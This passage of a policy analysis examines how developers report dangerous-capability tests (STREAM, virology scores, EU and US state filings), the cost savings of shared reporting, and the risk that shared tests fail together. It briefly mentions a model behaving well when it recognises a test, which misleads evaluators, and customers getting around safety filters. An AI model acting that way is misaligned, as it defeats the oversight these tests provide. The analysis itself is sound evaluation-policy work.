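The difference between versions of that virology test also affected o3's results. The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from several. Both o3 and o1, an earlier model, scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1.

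SecureBio later tested the two models with its recommended format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The second format is harder partly because guessing is much less likely to succeed. On a question with five options, a model that picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding a single correct answer. If it must decide which of the five are correct, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible selections and only one is right, so a random guess has about a 3% chance. Partial knowledge also helps less, because a model can recognise one correct option and still miss another. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may be saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

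The answer format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early edition of the test with a slightly different set of questions. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards. However, the report did not explain how the choice of format might have affected the result.

The choice of format could easily decide whether a model exceeds a capability threshold. If the threshold were 50%, both models would exceed it in the easier format and neither would in the harder one. If it were 40%, only o3 would exceed it in the harder format.

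A reader also needs to know how many questions there were. If each model had answered a separate set of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between 44% and 35% would be about 13 percentage points, and the nine-point gap could be luck. With 400 questions each, the margin would be about 7 points, and luck would be unlikely to explain the gap. STREAM has criteria for reporting the number of questions, the uncertainty and the answer format, so a report that met them would let a reader do this calculation. But companies could meet these criteria while using different answer formats, so two developers could both report their virology tests fully and still publish scores that shouldn't be compared.

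### Has anyone taken STREAM up?

A second version of STREAM does not appear to have come out in 2026, and nobody seems to have published full scores for that year's model reports. The nearest thing to a follow-up is Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a November survey that includes OpenAI's report on GPT-5. It covers some of the same details, such as elicitation and human baselines, but uses its own criteria, so it can't show whether reports have improved by STREAM's measure. Reed and colleagues had the general impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

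Delaney and colleagues recommend STREAM for the chemical and biological parts of an internal-use report, so the two formats can be used together. SecureBio follows a competing standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, when it assesses models before release. AEF-1 is meant to keep outside assessments independent and transparent.

Governments have also begun to describe what they want from these reports. Members of an international network of public bodies on AI measurement have published a series of posts on good practice, and the EU AI Office's safety unit contributed to it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, has a list that overlaps heavily with STREAM's: the purpose of the test, its method, the model's settings, and the uncertainty and limits of the result. The list also includes any conflict of interest between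 the evaluator and the developer, which STREAM's checklist lacks. The post also mentions a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

This advice has no legal force, but it is the clearest sign so far that officials in different places want similar information. The Canadian post also warns that overly rigid formats could encourage companies to game them. That is a fair concern about any checklist with a score, though readers would benefit if a developer raised its STREAM score by disclosing more.

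The tests have changed more than the checklist. In a 2026 pre-release assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio used questions that required selecting every correct answer or writing a response, so o3's single-choice format would no longer match the test maker's practice. SecureBio's public dashboard shows that frontier models have surpassed human-expert baselines, which makes the comparison with experts, one of STREAM's most useful fields, less informative. When models did worse than experts, a developer could cite the gap as evidence that a dangerous ability was absent. Now that models do better, the comparison rarely rules out such an ability, and the developer has to report what other evidence it relied on.

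### One test result in every filing

Suppose a large developer has trained a new model with 2×10^26 FLOP, and its staff are already using it. On 1 February 2027 the company finishes testing it on 200 virology questions, with the safety filters off. The model identifies every correct answer on 52% of them. Human experts scored 30%, and the best public model, which is the company's own, scored 40%. The company plans to release the new model in Europe, California and New York on 10 March.

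| Document | Where the result belongs | What the developer writes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use report under the guide | Insider threats, under means | 52%, compared with 40% for the best public model | By 15 February, if the company follows the guide |
| EU model report | Risk analysis and the reasons for accepting the risk | The score, how the company tested the model, the safeguards and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Before 10 March |
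| California and New York transparency reports | Summary of the catastrophic-risk assessment and its results | A short account of the result and the company's conclusion | By 10 March |
| California and New York internal-use summaries | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | What the result means for the company's own use of the model | By 30 April in New York; on a three-month or other agreed schedule in California |
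| Hiroshima submission | Answers about how the organisation identifies and tests for risks | That it runs such tests; the score is optional | When it next reports |

The evidence is the same in every row. The company could record it once, using STREAM's fields, and put that record in the system card it publishes with the model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that California accepts a system card as the transparency report if the card has the required information. New York has a similar rule. The full record could also go into the European model report, along with any details too sensitive to publish.

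The company would have to write the conclusions separately. For the two states, it must judge the result against the definition of catastrophic risk, and a score of 52% on a troubleshooting test doesn't settle that. For the EU, it must defend the risk that remains after safeguards. For the guide, it must explain what a malicious employee could do with a model that scores 12 points higher than the best public one. The states and the EU also have fields for the role of outside evaluators, which the company would fill in differently if SecureBio had run the test.

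The guide's 14-day deadline looks more useful given these dates. Without it, New York's regulator might not receive the internal-use summary until seven weeks after the model's release, when staff would have been using the model for at least three months. The regulator could read the transparency report on the company's website in March, but that report would cover the released model, and staff may have been using a version with fewer safeguards.

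Suppose the company had also run the test with the filters on, and the model had refused most of the questions and scored 6%. The 6% is relevant to what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and the 52% to what an employee with the unfiltered version, or a customer who got around the filters, could get. SB 53's list of contents for a transparency report has no separate entry for whether the filters were on. A short public summary might therefore give only the lower figure, which a court could find misleading even though it is accurate. STREAM requires the developer to state which safeguards were active during the test, so a reader would at least know what the 6% measured.

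## Does shared research reduce duplicated work?

In the virology example, the company ran its test once and used the result in several documents. Without a common record, it would still have run the test only once, but it would have repeated more of the writing. How much work shared research saves therefore depends on which work a company would otherwise repeat.

### Three kinds of cost

Reporting a risk costs a developer money in three ways. *Testing* means designing a test, running it and paying any outside evaluators. *Writing up* means turning the results into the document that each authority wants. *Legal checking* means working out what each law requires and whether the document meets it. A company would have to do all three for California alone. *Fragmentation* is only the extra work caused by differences between regimes, and aligning their requirements can remove only that work.

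Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a model for biological risks takes 200 working days, each write-up takes 20 and each legal check takes 10. Testing the model once and writing separate reports for the EU, California and New York laws would take 200 + 60 + 30 = 290 days. If the company instead spends 20 days writing a common record and 5 days adapting it for each law, the writing takes 35 days instead of 60. The lawyers still have three documents to check, so the total falls to 265 days, a saving of about 9%.

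If the EU and New York each required a new run of the test, that would add 400 days. Persuading both to accept the first run would save 16 times as many days as the common record did.

Little testing is currently duplicated. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice prescribes a particular test, so the results of one run can be used in all the reports. But testing could become the largest source of duplicated work if New York's Binghamton centre and the outside evaluators under the Code each wanted their own results.

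Legal checking is the hardest work to share. A published crosswalk can spare a company's lawyers some reading, but the lawyers still have to compare the company's own facts with each law, and the company pays the penalty if the crosswalk is wrong.

The savings also go mostly to companies that can easily do without them. If a specialist's day costs $2,000, the 25 days saved above are worth $50,000, or 0.01% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for the heaviest state duties. A larger company would hardly notice the savings, though its safety staff might notice the freed time, because the people who write these reports are often the ones who understand the tests.

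Shared research helps a smaller developer in a different way. The $300 million company in the earlier comparison has few duties in the two states, so it has less work to duplicate. But it may not employ any virologists, and a ready-made test would spare it from designing its own. The company would get this benefit even if the EU were the only regime. Regulators would also save time if several developers filled in the same template, because they could find the same information in the same place.

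### The first Hiroshima round

The G7's Hiroshima framework is the best place to look for direct evidence, because it has completed a round of reporting and researchers have asked the participants about it. When it launched in February 2025, the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* claimed that aligning the questions with other risk management systems "reduces redundancy in reporting requirements". Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed common expectations across countries. Neither document gave figures. But Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the voluntary layer was adding complexity for developers.

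The round produced 25 reports. The OECD's 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, draws on 20 of them, according to its abstract. The other five arrived later in the year, though the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the analysis as based on all 25.

Participants liked the exercise mainly because answering its 39 questions made legal, technical and executive staff talk to one another and agree on who was responsible for what, according to the OECD's summary of findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. They also asked for simpler forms, questions suited to their role, and closer alignment with national and international initiatives. The request for closer alignment suggests that the framework had not removed their duplicated work.

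The effort that reporting took varied a great deal. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 companies to report, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Some companies had mostly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect new data and write new documents. Several Japanese companies found it hard to coordinate the departments involved. Several interviewees complained that the questionnaire was too long and that its questions overlapped, so the form itself created some duplication. Some hoped that linking the framework to national laws would eventually simplify their reporting.

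For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read 24 of the reports, collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public interest groups, and interviewed people who had helped design the framework. They found that the framework still had to address "concerns about costs, duplication, and strategic positioning". Small firms often lacked the staff and policy knowledge to answer its questions, and service companies couldn't always find out how their suppliers had trained a model. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped shape the framework submitted a report; Meta and Mistral AI did not.

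Neither study measured time or money. Ema and colleagues spoke only to companies that had finished the questionnaire, which probably excluded those that found it hardest. Bogen and colleagues recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so their survey shows what kinds of complaint exist but not how common they are.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* gives the closest available figure, estimating that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours, depending on what information is available and how much internal coordination it needs. The first-round reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and a company could write 60 pages in four hours only if most of the text already existed. If the estimate is right for a well-prepared company, reusing earlier work could save it at most half a day on the questionnaire. A shared questionnaire doesn't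 reduce the larger amount of work needed to produce the answers in the first place.

### Who came back for version 2.0

The OECD designed version 2.0 partly to answer these complaints. It has a simpler structure and separate sets of questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI systems, so a small firm can skip the questions that don't apply to it. The OECD tested it with organisations from seven countries.

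By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports from the new round, 10 more than in the first. At least 15 of the original 25 submitters had returned, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which suggests they found the exercise worth repeating. Only about 20 of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report had done so. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that still had not reported. Anthropic had reported without pledging.

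The simpler form may have helped small firms, but its effect is hard to separate from that of publicity. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP, submitted ten of the 35 reports, compared with none in the first round.

Most of these organisations do not train frontier models, so SB 53 and RAISE presumably place no duties on them, and they have little work to duplicate. The growth in participation is therefore better evidence of interest in AI governance than of savings for companies that must report under several regimes.

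A company also can't submit its Hiroshima report in place of a state filing, although that would save the most work. On its page of submitted reports, the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". The company can still copy its Hiroshima answers into the state filing where they fit.

### What developers reuse

No developer appears to have said that it took a report filed under one regime and submitted it under another. Anthropic and OpenAI have done something similar by writing one text for several purposes.

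Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's existing Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers. The hub is organised by subject, such as outside testing and cybersecurity, and each section lists the voluntary commitments it relates to, including the Hiroshima code of conduct and the promises companies made in Seoul. Anthropic says it chose this structure because the commitments overlap considerably.

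Linking to its hub instead of answering in the form must have saved Anthropic a good deal of writing, but it left more work for readers. Anyone who wants to know how Anthropic classifies risks has to leave the report and find the right section of the hub, which may have changed since April 2025. Anthropic has since updated the hub, most recently in July 2026, and has renamed some of the sections the report cites. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer inside the form, even if they have to paste in existing text, because changing links make it hard to compare companies or follow one over time. Pasting takes little more effort than linking, so a company could follow this advice and still avoid most of the extra writing.

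Both companies also use a single framework to meet several sets of legal requirements. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". In May OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both California's law and the EU's Code. Both documents include harmful manipulation as a risk, which the Code requires and California's law does not. The companies evidently decided that writing one framework for the longer list of risks was easier than maintaining two.

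However, Anthropic still keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, voluntary policies that predate the laws, because both go beyond what regulators require. Each company therefore has two frameworks instead of one, though separate documents for Brussels and Sacramento would have made three. Neither company says how much time the combined document saved. Each company's own staff combined the texts, so even a measured saving would be evidence that reuse in general saves time, not that outside research does.

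### The $600 billion estimate

The largest estimate in this debate mostly measures extra tax revenue, not savings from less duplicated work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributed about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That leaves about $39 billion, or less than 7%, from all other sources.

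The estimate counts gains to the government, not what developers spend on overlapping safety reports. It relies on CCIA's own assumptions about productivity and about how much removing state laws would speed up adoption. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, and most of the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier models. Even if the figure were right, preemption would achieve the saving by abolishing rules, whereas a shared test or template leaves the rules in place and is meant to make them cheaper to follow.

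Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much work any shared AI safety output has saved. The claim that such outputs reduce work is based on the reasonable observation that copying takes less work than writing, and on what happened in other industries.

### Chemicals: one test, many countries

The best-known precedent is the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemical safety tests, which dates from a binding 1981 decision by the OECD's council. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess that chemical.

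A test guideline specifies how to run the experiment, including how to choose the doses and how long to observe the animals. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory plans, records and stores its work, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country, and the countries review one another's inspection programmes, so a regulator in Tokyo can rely on a study from a German laboratory it has never visited.

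Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Japan and the United States. It needs a long-term cancer study in rodents, which can cost more than €1 million. Under the system, the company pays for one study, whereas each country could otherwise ask for its own. The Japanese and American regulators have to accept the data but not the German authority's conclusion, so they can still decide that the pesticide is too dangerous or ask for another kind of test that Germany did not require.

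The OECD's own 2019 report, *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, estimates that governments and industry save about €309 million a year, roughly twice the OECD's 2010 estimate. The main part of the calculation multiplies the number of tests that companies would otherwise have had to repeat by their cost. The OECD then subtracts the cost of running its chemicals programme.

The estimate's weak point is the number of tests that companies would have repeated, since nobody can observe what regulators would have demanded without the system. Some would surely have accepted good foreign data anyway. The OECD also runs the system whose value it is estimating. Still, it is hard to doubt that the system saves money. These studies are expensive and many chemicals are sold in several countries, so avoiding even a modest share of repeats would save a lot.

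The saving seems to have come at least partly from the duty to accept the data, not just from the common method. Laboratories in countries outside the system can follow the same published guidelines, which makes their studies easier to understand, but regulators in member countries are free to reject the results. India was in this position until it joined as a full participant in 2011. Before then, an Indian laboratory could have run a study exactly as the guideline described, and its customer might still have had to pay for another one elsewhere.

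The duty to accept foreign studies would not have worked without the common method, though, because no government would agree to accept every study however the laboratory had carried it out. Joining also changed more than the legal duty, since India had to show that its inspections were good enough before other countries had to accept its data.

### Banks: many rules, one questionnaire

A large American bank may answer to several federal and state regulators, each of which asks about cybersecurity in its own words. The bank can use the same firewall for all of them, but its staff have to explain it several times.

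In 2018 an industry body, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, published a common cybersecurity profile to deal with this. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit set up by financial companies, now maintains it. The first version condensed about 2,300 regulatory provisions into 277 statements about a company's security, such as whether it keeps an inventory of its systems. The profile links each statement to the rules it helps to address. A company first answers a few questions about its size and importance, and a small bank then gets a shorter list of statements than a large one.

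This is the hub arrangement described earlier, with the profile as the common list and the institute keeping the links current.

The claimed benefit is mostly a reduction in the number of questions. The profile condenses 2,300 provisions into 277 statements, a reduction of 88%, but this doesn't mean 88% less work, because one statement can correspond to eight provisions and need evidence for all of them, and the bank must still have the security measures in place. Industry groups also said that security teams were spending around 40% of their time on compliance before the profile, but not all of that time went to duplicated work. Both figures come from the industry that wrote the profile and wanted regulators to use it. Neither compares the hours that the same banks spent before and after adopting it.

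No regulator had to accept the profile, but regulators became willing to let banks use it. In 2019 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US banking regulators coordinate, listed it among several tools banks could use to assess themselves. The council said it did not endorse any tool and that the tools were not examination programmes. It retired its own assessment tool in 2025 and again mentioned the profile as one alternative. An examiner can still ask a bank that has completed the profile for something else.

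Banks still needed regulators' permission to use the profile instead of the regulators' own questionnaire. A bank that had to complete both would have gained little from the profile and might have ended up with more work. Once regulators let banks choose, the common format could replace some of the writing and legal comparison. The format accounted for most of the reduction in work, and the authorities mainly had to allow its use.

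### Format or acceptance?

The two precedents cut different costs, which is why they needed different things from the authorities.

| | Chemical safety data | Banks' cybersecurity profile | AI reports under the four regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Test methods and laboratory rules | Statements linked to each regulator's rules | Tests, thresholds and templates that a developer can choose to use |
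| Main cost it can cut | Repeated testing | Repeated writing and legal comparison | Repeated writing, and some legal comparison |
| Must another authority accept it? | Yes, the data | No, but US banking regulators let banks use it for self-assessment | No |
| Claimed saving | About €309 million a year, by the OECD's estimate | About 2,300 provisions reduced to 277 statements, by the industry's count | No measured figure |

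AI reporting currently looks more like banking, in that developers mostly repeat explanations rather than experiments. A common format can therefore save some work without an international agreement. For example, one system card can already serve both states without either having to recognise the other's decision.

The banking comparison is too optimistic in one respect. The United States has thousands of banks and credit unions, so even a small saving for each can pay for a central team that tracks every rule. The Code's drafters wrote its safety chapter with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. Suppose a good crosswalk takes 300 days to build and saves each developer 25 days. It would need 12 users to break even, before counting the work of updating it as the laws change. There might be too few frontier developers to reach that point. If hundreds of models eventually come under the EU's duties,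 as the drafters fear, the case for a crosswalk will be stronger.

Chemical testing becomes the better comparison if authorities start to require separate test runs. A developer might then have to give evaluators in Brussels and New York access to the same unreleased model, and each team might spend weeks learning how to get the best performance out of it. A common test would prevent this duplication only if each authority also agreed to use the other's results and had reason to trust them. The AI regimes have no shared equivalent of good laboratory practice or the inspections that support it, although standards for outside evaluators, such as AEF-1, could become part of one.

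Even with such an agreement, each accepted AI result would probably save less work than a chemical study. A pesticide's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so regulators can rely on one good study for a long time. AI developers replace or retrain their models within months, and they keep finding better ways to elicit a model's capabilities. A result that New York accepted in March might describe a model the company had stopped selling by autumn.

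## When is one shared test more dangerous than several different ones?

If several authorities rely on one AI test, they save the cost of other tests but lose the chance that a different test would catch its mistakes. They lose less the more often the separate tests would have made the same mistakes.

### Three authorities and a dangerous ability

Suppose three authorities each use a different test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. When a model has this ability, each test misses it 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three tests miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the authorities all use the same test, the chance that they all miss it is 10%.

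Most real tests would fall somewhere in between. Two teams might write different questions but consult the same expert, or use the same poor prompts. When several checks fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. For example, two pressure sensors in a factory can both stop working because solids have blocked the pipe connection they share.

The usual way to calculate this risk is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides, the model divides each check's failures into two parts. A fraction β has a common cause that makes every check fail at once, and the rest are independent. If each of *n* tests misses with probability *p*, then:

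P(all miss) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and the second is the chance that every test misses for its own reasons. With three tests, a 10% miss rate and β = 0.2, the chance that all three miss is 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or 2.05%. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, so adding a fourth authority with a similar test would only lower the chance to 2.00%, whereas a fourth test fully independent of the other three would cut it to a tenth of its previous level.

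| Out of 1,000 dangerous AI models | Three independent tests | Three tests with some common causes (β = 0.2) | One shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three authorities | 1 | About 21 | 100 |
| Missed by at least one authority | 271 | About 241 | 100 |
| Total misses, counting each authority separately | 300 | 300 | 300 |

### What a shared test has to achieve

The total number of misses is the same in all three cases, because each authority misses 100 of the 1,000 models whatever the others do. Sharing a test only changes whether another authority catches a model that one has missed. This matters only if one authority's discovery can protect the others, for instance because that authority warns them or the developer withdraws the model everywhere.

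Separate tests can even be worse than a shared one if discoveries don't spread, so that each authority can keep a dangerous model out of only its own market. A criminal needs only one place where the model is on sale, and a pathogen released there could spread to all three. Independent tests give the authorities more chances to catch a dangerous model, but 271 models get past at least one authority, compared with 100 under a shared test.

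A shared test might also be better than the tests it replaces. If the three authorities pooled their budgets and wrote a test that missed less than about 2% of dangerous models, it would do better on every row of the table than three 10% tests with β = 0.2. A pooled test that missed 5% would be harder to judge, because it would halve the total number of misses to 150, but all three authorities would miss the same 50 models instead of about 21.

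The break-even miss rate for a pooled test is roughly β times the original miss rate, so it depends on how alike the separate tests already are. With β = 0.05, the pooled test would have to miss fewer than 0.6% of dangerous models to leave fewer undetected by everyone than the separate tests would. With β = 0.5, it would only have to miss fewer than 5%, because the separate tests would already often miss the same models.

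Separate tests also raise more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm from three independent tests is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for one shared test. Each false alarm might force the developer to delay a release or pay for more testing, and officials who had seen many false alarms might become slower to believe a real one.

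The authorities could reduce false alarms by acting only when two of the three tests agreed. With independent tests, the false alarm rate would fall below 1%, but the chance of failing to act on a dangerous model would rise from 0.1% to 2.8%. With β = 0.2, that chance would be just under 4%. Changing the number of checks that must agree doesn't reduce the common-cause part of this risk, as Rausand and Lundteigen show for two arrangements of safety equipment. In practice, the authorities act under separate laws and don't vote on whether to act.

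### Why separate tests can fail together

Most of these results depend on β, and 0.2 is only an assumption. Engineers estimate β for safety equipment from failure records, expert judgement or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, has 37 questions about things like how far apart the devices are and how well staff are trained. It gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment, while an older checklist goes up to 30%. These figures are rough even for hardware, and critics say many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and its scores unexplained.

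Nobody appears to have estimated β for AI risk tests. It could easily be higher than for pressure sensors, because people who work separately may still find the same parts of a problem difficult. The best-known evidence comes from a 1986 study of *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method was supposed to make software very reliable, on the assumption that separate teams would make different mistakes.

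Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

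Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have implied only about 126 inputs with shared failures.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 97 inputs, and a program from the University of Virginia failed on 94 of those. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine Virginia programs. An average such as β = 0.2 could therefore be badly wrong for a particular pair of tests, and two authorities in different countries could happen to use a pair that nearly always fails together.

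About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero but forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the instructions, which they had revised after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary checking may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, improving each test separately could lower its miss rate while raising β.

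Difficulty can have a large effect even when the tests share no questions, authors or methods. Suppose 90% of dangerous models are easy to catch and each test misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard to catch and each test misses 55%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance that all three tests miss is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or about 1.7%, instead of 0.1%. That is close to the result with β = 0.2.

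Knight and Leveson studied one small program written by students, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method still attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents ran models from several companies and worked from the original specification, and 48 of their programs passed the trial cases. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different agent or programming language did not remove the overlap. Many of the programs contained the same geometry mistake. To check whether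 three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

Taking a majority vote of three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was good at overruling that program but couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

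In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to 12 language models. Here too, a majority vote among three programs fell short, achieving only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when the same model had written all three. Choosing different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

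If the three authorities' tests also achieved 43% of the possible improvement, the chance that all of them would miss a dangerous ability would fall from 10% to about 5.7%, not to 0.1%. Programs aren't risk tests, and the programs voted while the authorities would not, so 5.7% is only an illustration. But it is one reason to suspect that β = 0.2 is optimistic.

Several things are likely to cause the same errors in different authorities' tests of dangerous abilities. Few people know enough virology to write good questions, so the authorities may consult the same experts. They may also read the same papers about how an attack would happen and overlook the same route. They depend on the developer for access, and if it gives them all a version with safety filters on, they may all underestimate what the unfiltered model can do. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test could also mislead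 every authority, however different their questions are.

Rausand and Lundteigen call a feature that exposes several checks to the same cause of failure a *coupling factor*, and their examples include shared design, procedures and staff. The number of organisations running tests is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the tests give. Two tests from one organisation that examine the ability in different ways, such as a written quiz and a supervised laboratory exercise, could be more independent than two similar tests from different countries.

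### When every authority chooses the best test

Authorities might also give up useful variety without planning to. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a similar problem in hiring. In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

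If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second has to take the next name on the same list. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, the evaluator would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might spot a good one whom the algorithm had wrongly placed near the bottom.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that leaves the two firms worse off when both use it. Each firm gets a better hire on average by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet the two would hire better people overall if both used human evaluators. This resembles Braess's paradox in road traffic, where opening a new road can slow everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

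The proof requires two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second on that list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain. One standard way of modelling ranking errors always meets both conditions. Another never meets the first condition, so sharing the algorithm does no harm. In an example with 15 candidates and a third kind of error, the second firm does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

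The losses in their ordinary examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms, each gets an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. The loss can be much larger in specially constructed cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight limit on the loss in a different model of hiring and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk". It leaves open how serious the problem is in other models.

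The incentive is the part of this argument that applies best to AI testing. The three authorities in the earlier example each had a 10% miss rate, with β = 0.2. If somebody offered all three the same test with an 8% miss rate, an authority judged on its own record would sensibly accept, since it would miss 80 dangerous models in 1,000 instead of 100. But if all three accepted, those 80 models would escape every authority, compared with about 21 before.

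The size of the effect in hiring doesn't apply to AI regulation, because authorities don't compete for models as firms compete for workers. A firm that hires a candidate leaves one fewer for the others, but New York can examine a model that Europe has already examined. The hiring result would apply more directly if two short-staffed authorities divided the work, each thoroughly inspecting one model that the other hadn't chosen. If both used the same ranking of the models' apparent danger, a model whose danger it underestimated might not be inspected.

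### How well the example fits the four regimes

The example gives each authority its own test, but developers run most tests themselves and can reuse one result under all three laws. The regimes may therefore already depend on the same test for any single AI model. If all developers adopted one published test, the main loss would be the variety between companies' tests. A flaw in the shared test could hide the same ability in several companies' models, whereas a different test at one company might have revealed it and prompted the others to look for it. The example will fit the regimes better if the Binghamton centre in New York and the outside evaluators under the EU's Code begin to run their own tests.

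Nobody knows β for such tests, and measuring it would be hard. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. AI evaluators would have trouble establishing independence even at much lower levels of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that three tests miss together less than 2% of the time, they would need about 150 models already known to be dangerous, even if they never saw a joint miss. They could use older models or train some specially, but a method that works on those might still fail on the next frontier model.

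The authorities also have unequal powers, so a discovery by the OECD may do much less to stop a dangerous model than the same discovery by the AI Office. Giving up the AI Office's best test for the sake of variety would make little sense if the different test belonged to a body that couldn't act on the result.

Authorities also may not share what they find, especially if the developer's filing is confidential. If β = 0.2 and each finding has a 50% chance of reaching each of the other authorities, any one authority would remain unaware of a dangerous ability about 4% of the time, twice as often as if they shared every finding. With no sharing, it would remain unaware 10% of the time, so any common test that missed the ability less than 10% of the time would leave it better informed.

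## Have shared methods spread errors in practice?

No authority under the four regimes has made developers use a common test, so there is no example yet of a flawed test misleading several regulators at once. The closest evidence from AI comes from public benchmarks that many developers use to show what their models can do. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI reported serious flaws in three of them, which measure coding and mathematical ability. No law prescribes these benchmarks, and nobody appears to have traced an unsafe release to a wrong score, but they can influence safety decisions. OpenAI tracks its models' coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, which helps determine when a model needs stronger safeguards.

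### Three flawed benchmarks

| Benchmark | How long developers relied on it | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | August 2024 to February 2026 | Flaws in at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems, out of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | At least eight months | About 30% of 731 public tasks broken |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | February 2025 to June 2026 for the main set | Errors in 42% of 350 problems |

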